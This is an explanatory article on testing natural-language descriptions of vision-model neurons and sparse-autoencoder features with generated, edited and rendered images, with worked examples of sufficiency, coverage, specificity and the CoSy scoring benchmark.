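# Testing vision neuron descriptions with generated and edited images

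## Vision units, their descriptions and the images used to test them

A neural network that processes images contains thousands of internal components, and each outputs a number for every image. Some respond strongly to things people have words for, such as dog fur, car wheels or bow ties. Since 2017, researchers have built automated methods that attach a short text to each component, naming what it responds to. These texts help people audit a model. For example, if a component responds to the snow behind a husky and not to the dog, that may explain why a classifier fails on huskies indoors.

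Many descriptions of vision units are wrong, so researchers test them, often with images made for the purpose. They generate pictures from the description, edit photographs to add or remove the thing it names, or render scenes in 3D software, and then check whether the unit's output changes as the description predicts. This works like a controlled experiment, but it assumes that a unit responds to an artificial picture of a bow tie as it does to a photograph of one. That assumption needs its own evidence.

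### Units and their activations

A unit is one measurable component of a vision model, and its activation is the number it outputs for an image. What counts as a unit depends on the architecture.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, or across the output of the previous layer. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, and the results form a grid called an activation map, which is one channel of the layer's output. The last stage of ResNet-50, a much-studied image classifier, has 2,048 channels, each with a 7 × 7 map for an input of 224 × 224 pixels. Researchers usually call a channel a "neuron", as Oikarinen and Weng do in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a paper on describing neurons automatically.

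To rank images by how strongly they excite a channel, one needs a single number per image, so the map has to collapse into one value. This step is pooling. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, a framework for evaluating descriptions, take the average over a map $y$ of width $w$ and height $h$:

$$a = \frac{1}{wh}\sum_{k,l} y_{kl}$$

The usual alternative to averaging over positions is to take the maximum, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a small bow tie drives one of the 49 positions to 9.8 and leaves the rest at zero, for an average of 0.2 and a maximum of 9.8. A faint texture that drives every position to 0.5 has an average and a maximum of 0.5, so it ranks above the bow tie by average but below it by maximum. Averaging also gives a close-up of a bow tie a higher score than a distant one, even though the unit is the same.

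A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Each layer updates every list using information from the other patches. A unit is one position in these lists, so it has one value per patch, and pooling works as before. Many transformers also have an extra list that gathers information about the whole image and doesn't correspond to any patch, so its entries need no pooling. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a method that proposes and refines descriptions, uses transformer layers whose output is already one list per image.

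Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so that each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network meant to separate them. Its encoder turns the list $e$ for one patch into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original from $z$:

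$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(e - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training sets the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ by penalising both the reconstruction error and the amount of activity in $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a sparse-autoencoder feature, which researchers describe and test like any other unit. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) extracted 24,576 such features from a single layer.

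Researchers still disagree about whether autoencoder features are easier to understand than neurons. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard quality measures for vision autoencoders with a score of how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from its description. The measures did not correlate with one another or with that score, so sparsity alone is not a reason to trust a feature's description.

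### How descriptions come about

Most methods run a large set of photographs through the model, often the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The photographs with the highest activations are the unit's top-activating images, and the description is essentially a caption for what they share. Network Dissection (Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared the regions where a channel was most active with human-drawn outlines of labelled concepts, and assigned a concept when the overlap (the shared area divided by the total area covered) exceeded 0.04. For MILAN (2022), Hernandez and colleagues trained a captioning model on descriptions people had written of sets of top-activating images. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to compare every photograph with 20,000 common English words, and picks the word whose scores best fit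 the unit's activations. It labels all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes. Researchers now also show the top-activating images to a vision-language model, a language model that accepts pictures. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses the top 20 images in this way to judge whether a unit responds to one feature or several.

Oikarinen and Weng judged CLIP-Dissect's descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. Kopf and colleagues point out that human ratings of this kind are limited because the people who write the reference texts usually look at the most strongly activating images. Agreement with their texts therefore shows that a description fits those images, but not necessarily that it fits the unit.

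### Why a description is a hypothesis

A unit's top-activating images have many properties in common, and the unit may respond to any of them. *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an article from MIT CSAIL, describes how MAIA, a software agent that designs and runs its own tests, examined one such unit. The top-activating images showed people in formal dress and close-ups of chins and necks, so the unit could plausibly have been responding to facial expressions, chins or neckties. When MAIA added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the activation rose.

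A simplified version of that case shows how such tests work. Suppose a unit's top-activating images all show men in suits, and one researcher proposes that the unit responds to faces, another to shirt collars and a third to bow ties. All three hypotheses predict high activation on the original photographs, but their predictions differ for many other images.

| Image | Faces | Collars | Bow ties |
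|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a suit and bow tie | high | high | high |
| Same man, bow tie removed | high | high | low |
| Same man, bow tie kept, bare neck in place of the collar | high | low | high |
| Dog wearing a bow tie | low | low | high |
| Open-necked shirt on a hanger | low | high | low |

Real units seldom give results this clear. If removing the tie lowers the activation by a third, the tie contributes, but so does something else. The unit might also respond only to a combination, such as a bow tie on a person, in which case neither the dog nor the man without his tie would activate it. That is why Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), who introduced MAIA in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, had the agent try a bow tie on a pet as well as on a child.

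Top-activating images are also a narrow sample of what a unit does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every ImageNet validation image. The 15 most activating images, the number MILAN uses, accounted for 0.258% of a neuron's total effect on average. That is more than eight times their share of the dataset, but over 99% of the effect came from other images. The most activating 10% of images accounted for only 31% of the effect.

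A unit can respond to different things at different activation levels. One of the neurons in that paper responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. This pattern may be common. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) varied the activation cut-off for 100 ResNet18 units and found that a wider band of high activations produced more colour labels and fewer scene labels. The problem also affects any test built on the description. If the description covers only skiing, images generated from it will show skiing, and the test may succeed without revealing the response to dog-like animals. One remedy is to base each description on both low- and high-activating images, as *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does for neurons in the visual cortex of macaques.

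The choice of photographs also matters. Stevens and colleagues looked for a feature that detects Brazilian imagery in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without text. They found one that was active on their pictures of Brazil, but its top-activating images in ImageNet were of lamps. In a transformer, even a well-chosen image may mislead about which part of it activates a feature. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that explanations from top-activating images work only when a feature is tied to a location, since a patch can carry information from the rest of the image.

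### What photographs leave undecided

The bow-tie question is hard to settle by searching for more photographs. Pictures of dogs in bow ties or shirts on hangers also differ from the original portraits in lighting, background, scale and much else, and any of these differences might explain a change in activation. The dataset probably doesn't include a photograph of the same man in the same pose with his bow tie but without his collar.

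Sometimes a dataset can't show which feature a unit detects. Spawrious, a collection of artificial images of four dog breeds, pairs each breed with one kind of background, such as snow or beach, in its training set and scrambles the pairs in its test set. On the training images, a unit that detects a breed and one that detects the breed's usual background can look the same. MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), the project page for MAIA, shows both kinds of unit in a network trained on Spawrious. MAIA told them apart by experimenting with new images. Other useful combinations, such as Rott Shaham and colleagues' example of antelope horns on a horse, don't appear in real photographs.

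Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* that a description inferred from a fixed set of photographs is an observational hypothesis, subject to any biases in that set, and that testing it requires an intervention. The natural intervention for an image model is to show it a new image.

### Generating images from text

A text-to-image generator turns a prompt such as "a dog wearing a bow tie" into a picture. Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey, describe the design of Stable Diffusion, which made the approach popular. An encoder first compresses a training image into a smaller grid of numbers, $z_0$. Training then mixes this grid with random noise $\epsilon$:

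$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The schedule $\alpha_t$ falls as $t$ grows, so the grid contains less of the image and more noise. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy grid and the image's caption, which a text model has converted into numbers.

To generate an image, the program reverses this process, starting with a grid of pure noise. At each step, the network uses the prompt to predict the noise in the grid, and the program removes part of it. After the last step, a decoder turns the grid back into pixels. Because the network uses the prompt at every step, the prompt affects the composition early on and the details later.

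The starting noise comes from a random-number generator, which is initialised with a number called the seed. Reusing the seed with the same prompt and settings reproduces the picture, and changing only the seed gives a different dog, tie and room. Ji and colleagues vary the seed to make a set of test images from one description. An effect that appears across seeds is unlikely to come from one accidental background.

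Left to itself, the network follows prompts loosely. The standard correction is classifier-free guidance. During training the program occasionally withholds the caption, as *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) explains, so the network also learns to predict noise without one. At each generation step the program then makes both predictions, with the prompt $c$ and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

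$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

At $s = 1$ this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Larger values make the picture match the text more closely but reduce variety, a trade-off that *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The images used to test a unit may therefore lack a bow tie if guidance is too weak, or show fifty versions of much the same bow tie if it is too strong.

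Newer generators often use rectified flow, which learns straight paths from noise to image and so needs fewer steps, according to *DiTailed* (2026). Faster generation lets researchers test more units. *Mage-Flow* (Microsoft's Mage Team, 2026) reports a four-step model that makes a 1024 × 1024 image in 0.59 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 4.37 seconds for the full version. At the faster rate, generating fifty images for each of a thousand descriptions takes a little over eight hours. A researcher can then score each description by comparing the unit's activations on these images with its activations on control images that do not show the concept. Other methods skip the description and search directly for images that excite the unit.

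### Editing and rendering

Two generated images differ in many ways even when their prompts differ by one word. Editing changes one thing in an existing image, as needed for the second and third rows of the table. Zang and colleagues define addition as inserting a new object, and removal as taking an object out and filling the gap with a consistent background.

Instruction-based editors take a photograph and an instruction such as "remove the bow tie". They are usually image generators that receive the compressed source image as well as the text. InstructPix2Pix, which the original version of MAIA used, popularised this approach. The Mage Team's fast editor takes 1.02 seconds per edit. Because these editors regenerate the whole picture, removing the tie may also change the man's face or the lighting.

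Masked editing confines the change to one area of the photograph. One model finds the bow tie from its name, another traces its outline, and a generator fills in the outlined area, a procedure called inpainting. The researcher can then restore the original pixels everywhere else. This method suits removal well because the object marks the area to fill. Addition is harder because nothing in the photograph shows where the new object should go or how large it should be. The same difficulty affects the training of instruction-based editors. Zang and colleagues report that developers mostly obtain examples of addition by erasing an object and swapping the before and after images, so flaws in the erasing end up in the training data for addition.

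In rendering, someone builds a scene from 3D shapes, surface materials, lights and a camera, and software computes the picture without a learned image generator. Every property of the scene has a known value, so one can turn a model bow tie in steps of ten degrees while keeping the collar, the light and the background exactly the same. Prompts and editing instructions don't offer this much control. However, someone must model each object, and simple rendered scenes often look less like the photographs used to train the unit.

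## Testing for sufficiency, necessity and specificity

A description can be wrong in several ways, and different kinds of synthetic image reveal different errors. Someone who labels a unit "dog" may mean that dogs activate it, that it activates only when a dog is present, or that it stays inactive for similar animals such as wolves. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

Exact definitions of sufficiency, necessity and specificity require a yes-or-no version of the activation. Researchers usually choose a threshold, such as the value that only 5% of photographs exceed, and count the unit as firing when its activation is above it. Below, $F$ means that the unit fires on an image, $C$ means that the image shows the concept in the description, and a bar over a letter means "not".

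### The three claims

Sufficiency means that the unit fires when the concept is present. Researchers measure it as $P(F \mid C)$, the share of images of the concept on which the unit fires. They estimate this share by generating positive images from the description, as Ji and colleagues do for each concept they propose.

Necessity means, loosely, that the unit does not fire without the concept. This can be read in two ways:

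- Coverage is the share of the unit's firings in which the concept is present, $P(C \mid F)$. It measures how much of the unit's behaviour the description accounts for.
- Necessity under removal concerns an intervention. It starts from an image that shows the concept and fires the unit, and asks whether the firing stops when someone takes the concept out.

In logic, "if the unit fires, the concept is present" and "if the concept is absent, the unit does not fire" are the same statement. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, point out that probabilities have no such rule, so a high $P(C \mid F)$ says little about $P(\bar F \mid \bar C)$. Neither quantity describes an intervention. For that they cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose probability of a necessary cause, in the notation used here, is

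$$P(\bar F_{\bar C} \mid C, F)$$

The subscript means "after an intervention that removes the concept". The condition on the right restricts the question to images in which the concept is present and the unit fires, so firings without the concept don't count. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) quantifies this reading for classifiers by changing one feature, holding the rest fixed, and recording how often the output changes.

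Specificity means that near-miss images do not fire the unit. A near-miss image, such as a necktie for "bow tie" or a wolf for "dog", resembles the concept but lacks its defining feature. The measure is $P(\bar F \mid N)$, where $N$ stands for a near-miss image. Random control photographs are a much easier test, because a unit that responds to any furry animal, not just dogs, will still ignore most pictures of buildings and boats.

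Positive images test sufficiency, counterfactual edits that remove the concept test necessity under removal, and near-miss images test specificity. An edit that adds the concept to a photograph also tests sufficiency, but in a setting the researcher has chosen. Images made from the description cannot measure coverage, because coverage depends on everything that activates the unit, including things the description leaves out. Measuring coverage requires collecting images that activate the unit, usually photographs, and checking each one for the concept.

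### A worked example

Suppose that in a collection of 10,000 photographs, 2,000 show animals, 500 of those show dogs, and 50 of those show golden retrievers. A unit fires on 500 photographs: 450 of dogs (48 of them golden retrievers), 40 of other animals and 10 of other things. Three people each propose a description of the unit.

| Description | Photographs that show it | Of these, fire the unit | Sufficiency | Coverage |
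|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 50 | 48 | 0.96 | 9.6% |
| Dog | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 90% |
| Animal | 2,000 | 490 | 0.245 | 98% |

"Dog" is clearly the best of the three descriptions, but "golden retriever" has the highest sufficiency. If generated images behave like photographs here, a test that uses only images generated from the description will rank "golden retriever" first, even though that description leaves out more than 90% of the firings. Ranking by coverage alone leads to the opposite mistake of putting "animal" first.

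The unit stays inactive on 9,498 of the 9,950 photographs without a golden retriever, so $P(\bar F \mid \bar C)$ is 95%. This share does not reveal the problem either, because the unit rarely fires on anything and almost any description would score well on this measure.

Removing the concept does little to distinguish the three descriptions. If an editor erases the retriever from each of the 48 photographs that fired the unit, the dog disappears too, and the unit will probably stop firing. Erasing the animal from the 490 firing photographs of animals should have the same effect, so all three would pass. Replacing the retriever with a poodle is more informative, since a dog unit should keep firing. The result of a removal test therefore depends on what the editor puts in the concept's place.

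Near-miss images can show that "golden retriever" is too narrow if they include other dog breeds. The unit fires on 402 of the 450 dogs that are not golden retrievers, or 89%, so the description fails badly. For "dog", the natural near-misses are other animals, and the unit fires on only 40 of 1,500. But if the near-misses for "golden retriever" were only foxes, lions and teddy bears, that description would probably pass.

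Coverage also depends on the collection, so a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows which photographs it came from. Suppose the collection had only 50 dogs instead of 500, with the same 9,500 other photographs. The unit would fire on about 45 of the dogs and still on 50 other images, so the coverage of "dog" would fall to 47%, while sufficiency would stay at 0.90.

### Two kinds of error

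Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested descriptions of neurons in a language model for sufficiency and coverage, and the same logic applies to images. They took a description to mean that the neuron fires on every input that fits it and on no others. A Type I error is an input that fits the description but does not activate the neuron, which counts against sufficiency. A Type II error is an input that activates the neuron but does not fit the description, which counts against coverage.

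The descriptions came from a project in which GPT-4 labelled 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Each label had a score for how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. To look for Type I errors, they had GPT-3.5 write 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and place them in sentences. To look for Type II errors, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the passages fitted the description.

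The labels averaged 0.64 for sufficiency and 0.50 for coverage, even though they were among the best-scoring. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday.

The original scores had missed these errors because the project tested each neuron on ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The top passages all contain "2000", as the label predicts. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages will include it about 0.5% of the time. The label will therefore usually get a perfect score, although half of it is wrong. Testing a vision unit on its top-activating images and a few random photographs has the same weakness. Generating images of each thing in the description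 corrects it.

Sparse-autoencoder features can also fail on sufficiency even when their top examples look clean. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied features of a language model without using descriptions. They showed a second model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard measure of interpretability, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 to no more than a fifth. In a sample of new passages that had failed to activate a feature, human raters judged 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages, so the failures were not obviously due to poor imitation. For such features, the label may summarize the top examples fairly even though the feature responds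 to only some of the inputs that fit the label.

Huang and colleagues also ran an intervention test, but they changed neuron values rather than removing a concept from an image. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's value with the one it had taken for the year 2000. If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, it should now answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen using the GPT-4 descriptions did about as well as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept did far better. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

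This swap changes the unit while keeping the input fixed, which shows whether the rest of the model uses the unit to represent the concept. Recording the unit's response to a counterfactual edit of the input shows only what makes it fire, so a vision unit could pass every image test in this section and still have no effect on the model's output.

### Scores that overlook a bad description

Researchers have many ways to combine activations and concept labels into one score, and some of these favour descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 18 scores from the literature and from standard statistics into one framework. Each score compares a unit's activations across all the images with labels for whether each image shows the concept. The paper uses "precision" for sufficiency and "recall" for coverage. Some other papers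 swap these two terms, so readers need to check the definitions before comparing results.

Their two checks start with a correct description and damage its list of labels:

- The missing-labels test deletes half of the positive labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow.
- The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random images until there are twice as many, to imitate a description that is too broad.

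A reliable score should fall both when correct labels are deleted and when random labels are added. In the worked example, deleting half of the "dog" labels leaves about 250 labelled photographs, of which about 225 fire the unit. Sufficiency is still 0.90, but coverage drops from 90% to 45%. Adding 500 random labels instead cuts sufficiency to about 0.45 and leaves coverage almost unchanged. Both measures are therefore needed to detect both kinds of damage.

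Oikarinen and colleagues applied the checks to units with correct or best-matching labels in eight settings, covering vision and language models. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 in over 90% of cases on every test. AUC here, which they call "inverse AUC", is the probability that a random positive image activates the unit more than a random control image. Intersection over union is the number of images that both show the concept and fire the unit, divided by the number that do either.

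| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Coverage | 98.7% | 0% |
| AUC (positive against control images) | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of sufficiency and coverage) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Cosine similarity, however, is ruined by adding a constant to every activation. Correlation was also the best at matching units to their known concepts. But it failed the extra-labels test when computed on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, the kind of sample that had made the GPT-4 scores misleading.

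Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For an idealised unit that matches its concept perfectly, deleting half of the labels lowers the AUC by 0.17 if the concept appears in half of the images, but by only 0.0003 if it appears in 0.1% of them, as a single ImageNet class does. The drop is so small because the positives that lose their labels are a tiny share of the controls they are now counted among.

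Random deletions only roughly approximate real mistakes such as "golden retriever" for "dog". To check whether this mattered, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The overall pattern was much the same, which suggests that the worked example is also relevant to realistic mistakes.

Tests on generated images usually treat images generated from the description as positives and ordinary photographs as controls, but some of the controls may show the concept too. An evaluator therefore wants a score that tolerates missing labels, such as AUC or the difference in means, both of which Kopf and colleagues use. However, such a score will also tolerate a description that is too narrow. In the worked example, where the unit either fires or does not and ties count as half, the narrower description "golden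 retriever" gets an AUC of 0.955 against random photographs, while "dog" gets 0.925.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring sufficiency on generated images and coverage on existing ones, then combining the two, as the F1 score does. In the example, the F1 score is 0.17 for "golden retriever", 0.90 for "dog" and 0.39 for "animal". Another remedy is to have a model label whether each image, generated or not, shows the concept.

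Measuring coverage requires human or automatic judgments of many photographs, which can be expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) chooses the most informative images for people to rate and corrects for the uneven sampling. Its estimates apply to all inputs, not only the most activating ones, and cost about a thirtieth as much as those from uniform sampling. A statistical method for combining several people's ratings further reduces the number of ratings needed by a factor of about five.

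### Choosing near-miss images

Near-miss images matter most when a description names something that often appears alongside the real cause, as bow ties do with shirt collars.

The largest example of this approach comes from neuroscience. In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) looked for brain regions that represent particular concepts. They used a model that predicts how each of about 40,000 voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) will respond to an image. For each of 260 concepts, their program generates 200 positive images. A language model then names ten related concepts, such as "beach" or "wave" for "person surfing", and a generator makes ten images of each. The program also takes 50 positive images and tries ten edits on each to remove or replace the concept. If the concept is text, for example, an edited sign keeps its shape and background but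 shows patterns instead of letters. A vision-language model discards any of these near-misses that still contain the concept.

The program scores a voxel against the images most likely to prove the concept wrong. If $\bar a_+$ is the average response to positive images and $\bar a_{10}$ is the average response to the ten near-misses that excite the voxel most, the specificity score is

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\bar a_+ - \bar a_{10}\right) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a(x_i) - \max_j a(x_i^{(j)})\right)\right]$$

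Here $x_i^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th edited version of positive image $x_i$. A positive score means that the concept excites the voxel more than the closest alternative concepts do.

When the researchers chose regions by activation alone, 73.4% of the concepts were matched to a region that failed this comparison. One region that earlier work had linked to surfing also responded strongly to the near-misses, so water, people or body posture may explain its activity. Choosing regions by specificity, and reporting none where the evidence was weak, reduced failures to 23%. The advantage held for recorded brain responses to photographs as well as for predicted responses.

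The 73.4% figure partly reflects a strict standard. The score compares an average over positive images with the most extreme near-miss, so a region can respond more to the concept than to most alternatives and still fail. Faulty images can also cause a region to fail. Golbari and colleagues traced many of their remaining failures to broad concepts such as "sky" and "reflection", where the supposed near-misses often still showed the concept. A region that passes has been tested only against the alternatives the language model generated. Researchers can apply the same procedure to vision units more directly, because they can record the activations instead of predicting them.

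Choosing near-misses also requires a description with a clear boundary. Huang and colleagues cite the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", under which a question mark could be a positive example or a near-miss, depending on how one reads "specifically". More than 30% of the descriptions they examined contain the phrase "related to", which makes the boundary just as unclear.

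### Units that combine concepts

Some units fire on either of two concepts, and others need both together. Suppose an "or" unit fires on snow or on dogs, and its description is "snow". Generated pictures of snow make it fire, pictures of sand and white clouds do not, and removing the snow from a photograph of a ski slope stops the firing. The description passes the tests of sufficiency, specificity and removal, although it misses every firing caused by a dog. Only a coverage test reliably exposes the error. Removing the snow from a photograph of a husky might also expose it, because the unit would keep firing, but a researcher who doesn't suspect the error has no reason to choose that photograph.

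Suppose an "and" unit fires only on a bow tie worn by a person, but its description is just "bow tie". The description has perfect coverage, because every firing involves a bow tie. The unit also stops firing when the tie is removed and stays inactive for a man in a necktie. Only the sufficiency test can reveal the missing condition, and only if some of the generated bow ties are on dogs or shop displays.

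The table sets out the results to expect for an otherwise clean unit, given suitable images and no errors in generation or editing.

| Error | Description | What fires the unit | Sufficiency | Coverage | Removal | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Golden retriever | Dogs | passes | fails | passes | fails if other breeds are included |
| Too broad | Animal | Dogs | fails | passes | passes | passes |
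| Half of an "or" | Snow | Snow or dogs | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Half of an "and" | Bow tie | Bow tie on a person | fails if contexts vary | passes | passes | passes |
| Correlated concept | Bow tie | Shirt collar | passes | depends on how often they occur together | fails if the collar stays | fails if collars are included |

In practice, an edit can change the activation simply by disturbing the picture, so researchers use sham edits as a comparison.

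*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives language-model examples that resemble both kinds of combination. One feature responds to "under someone's belt", as in "experience under her belt", but its description is just "belt". Text generated from that description activates the feature poorly, while scores based on existing text remain high. For another feature, the description captures the main concept, but many of the strong activations come from unrelated text. A single overall score could hide the difference between these two faults. Ji and colleagues deal with "or" units earlier in the process by clustering the top-activating images and proposing concepts for each cluster. This can recover both halves of the "or" if both appear among those images. Developers of agents such as MAIA also test them on simulated units with built-in "and" and "or" rules.

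A third kind of combination is "this and not that". In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) show that units respond this way when one concept feeds them through a positive connection and another through a negative one. For example, a classifier's output for "Irish setter" may rise when it detects a setter's features and fall when it detects the snout of another breed. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation.

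Ordinary positive images can miss this suppression because generated pictures of a setter rarely include a spaniel. Editing a spaniel into an image can reveal the effect, but only if the original image already activates the unit. Many networks set negative values to zero, so if the unit starts out inactive, its output stays at zero whether the spaniel suppresses it or has no effect. Recording the value before that step avoids the problem.

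Some description methods produce labels containing "not", such as "water and not river". Hesse and colleagues warn that these labels usually come from overlap in a dataset. In this example, the regions where the unit was active did not coincide with regions marked as rivers, which could happen even if rivers had no effect on the unit. Adding a river to a photograph that activates the unit would show whether rivers affect it.

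## Scoring a description on images generated from it

In 2024, Kopf and colleagues turned the comparison between generated images and ordinary photographs into a standard procedure called CoSy (Concept Synthesis). Until then, researchers had mostly asked people to rate descriptions or tested them on output units, whose correct labels are the class names. CoSy needs neither raters nor known labels. It has since become a common benchmark, and later papers have changed its scores and controls and found weaknesses in both.

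### How CoSy works

CoSy takes a unit and a description and goes through three steps:

1. A text-to-image generator makes a set of positive images from the description. Kopf and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, to make 50 images per description. For models that recognise objects, the prompt was "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the description. For models that recognise scenes, it was "photo of".
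2. The vision model processes the generated images and a set of control photographs, and the program records the unit's activation for each, averaging over positions where necessary. The controls usually come from the validation set of the model's own training dataset.
3. The program compares the two sets of activations with two scores, the AUC and the mean activation difference.

Write $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the activations on the control photographs and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ for those on the generated images. The AUC is the share of all pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation:

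$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j]$$

The mean activation difference, or MAD, is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the controls:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - \bar a)^2}}$$

Suppose four control photographs give activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and two generated images give 0.35 and 0.5. The activation of 0.35 is higher than three of the controls and 0.5 is higher than all four, so the generated image has the higher activation in seven of the eight pairs, and the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. The generated images average 0.425 and the controls 0.25, a gap of 0.175. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation of the controls, about 0.129, gives a MAD of about 1.36.

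The two scores can rank descriptions differently. If another description produced two images that each activated the unit at 0.41, its AUC would be a perfect 1, but its MAD would be only 1.24. MAD is also sensitive to outliers. Changing the 0.5 in the original example to 5 leaves the AUC at 0.875 but raises the MAD to almost 19. Kopf and colleagues report both because AUC is robust to outliers, while MAD measures how strongly the unit responds.

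The AUC formula gives no credit for ties, which matters for units that usually output zero. Suppose a sparse-autoencoder feature outputs zero on nearly every photograph but activates on half of the generated images. The other half tie with the controls. If ties count as losses, the AUC is about 0.5, the same as chance, even though the feature responds far more often to the generated images. If ties count as half, as in Oikarinen and colleagues' version, the AUC is about 0.75. An AUC for a sparse feature is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper explains how it handled ties.

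### The check with known labels

Kopf and colleagues tested whether the scores distinguish correct descriptions from incorrect ones. They took 50 output units from each of four ImageNet classifiers and scored each unit once with images of its own class and once with images of a randomly chosen class.

| Model | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
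| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

True labels score close to the maximum AUC and random labels close to chance. The control photographs included some of the unit's own class, but leaving these out hardly changed the results. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, has twice the MAD of ResNet18 but almost the same AUC, so MAD values from different models are not directly comparable.

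Individual AUCs vary widely around these averages. For ResNet18, the AUCs of random labels had a standard deviation of 0.21. If they roughly follow a bell curve, about one random label in six scores above 0.68. An AUC of 0.7 for a single unit is therefore weak evidence for its description, although an average of 0.7 over 50 units would be well above chance.

Kopf and colleagues also repeated the image generation with ten seeds for six ImageNet classes. The AUC averaged 0.998, and its standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.004 for any class. Scores this close to 1 have little room to vary, so descriptions with middling scores may vary more across seeds.

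This is also an easy test. A random ImageNet class seldom resembles the true one, and an output unit is trained to separate its class from the others. The check shows that CoSy can distinguish "coffee mug" from "leatherback turtle" as a label for the coffee-mug unit. It doesn't show whether CoSy can distinguish "coffee mug" from "cup", because it included no near-miss images.

### The 2024 benchmark

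Kopf and colleagues then compared three description methods on hidden units. MILAN writes free-form captions, and CLIP-Dissect picks words from a list. INVERT, which Bykov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a labelled dataset to calculate how well the unit separates photographs of each class from all others, and picks the class with the highest AUC. It can also join classes with "and", "or" and "not", but the benchmark limited it to one class per unit.

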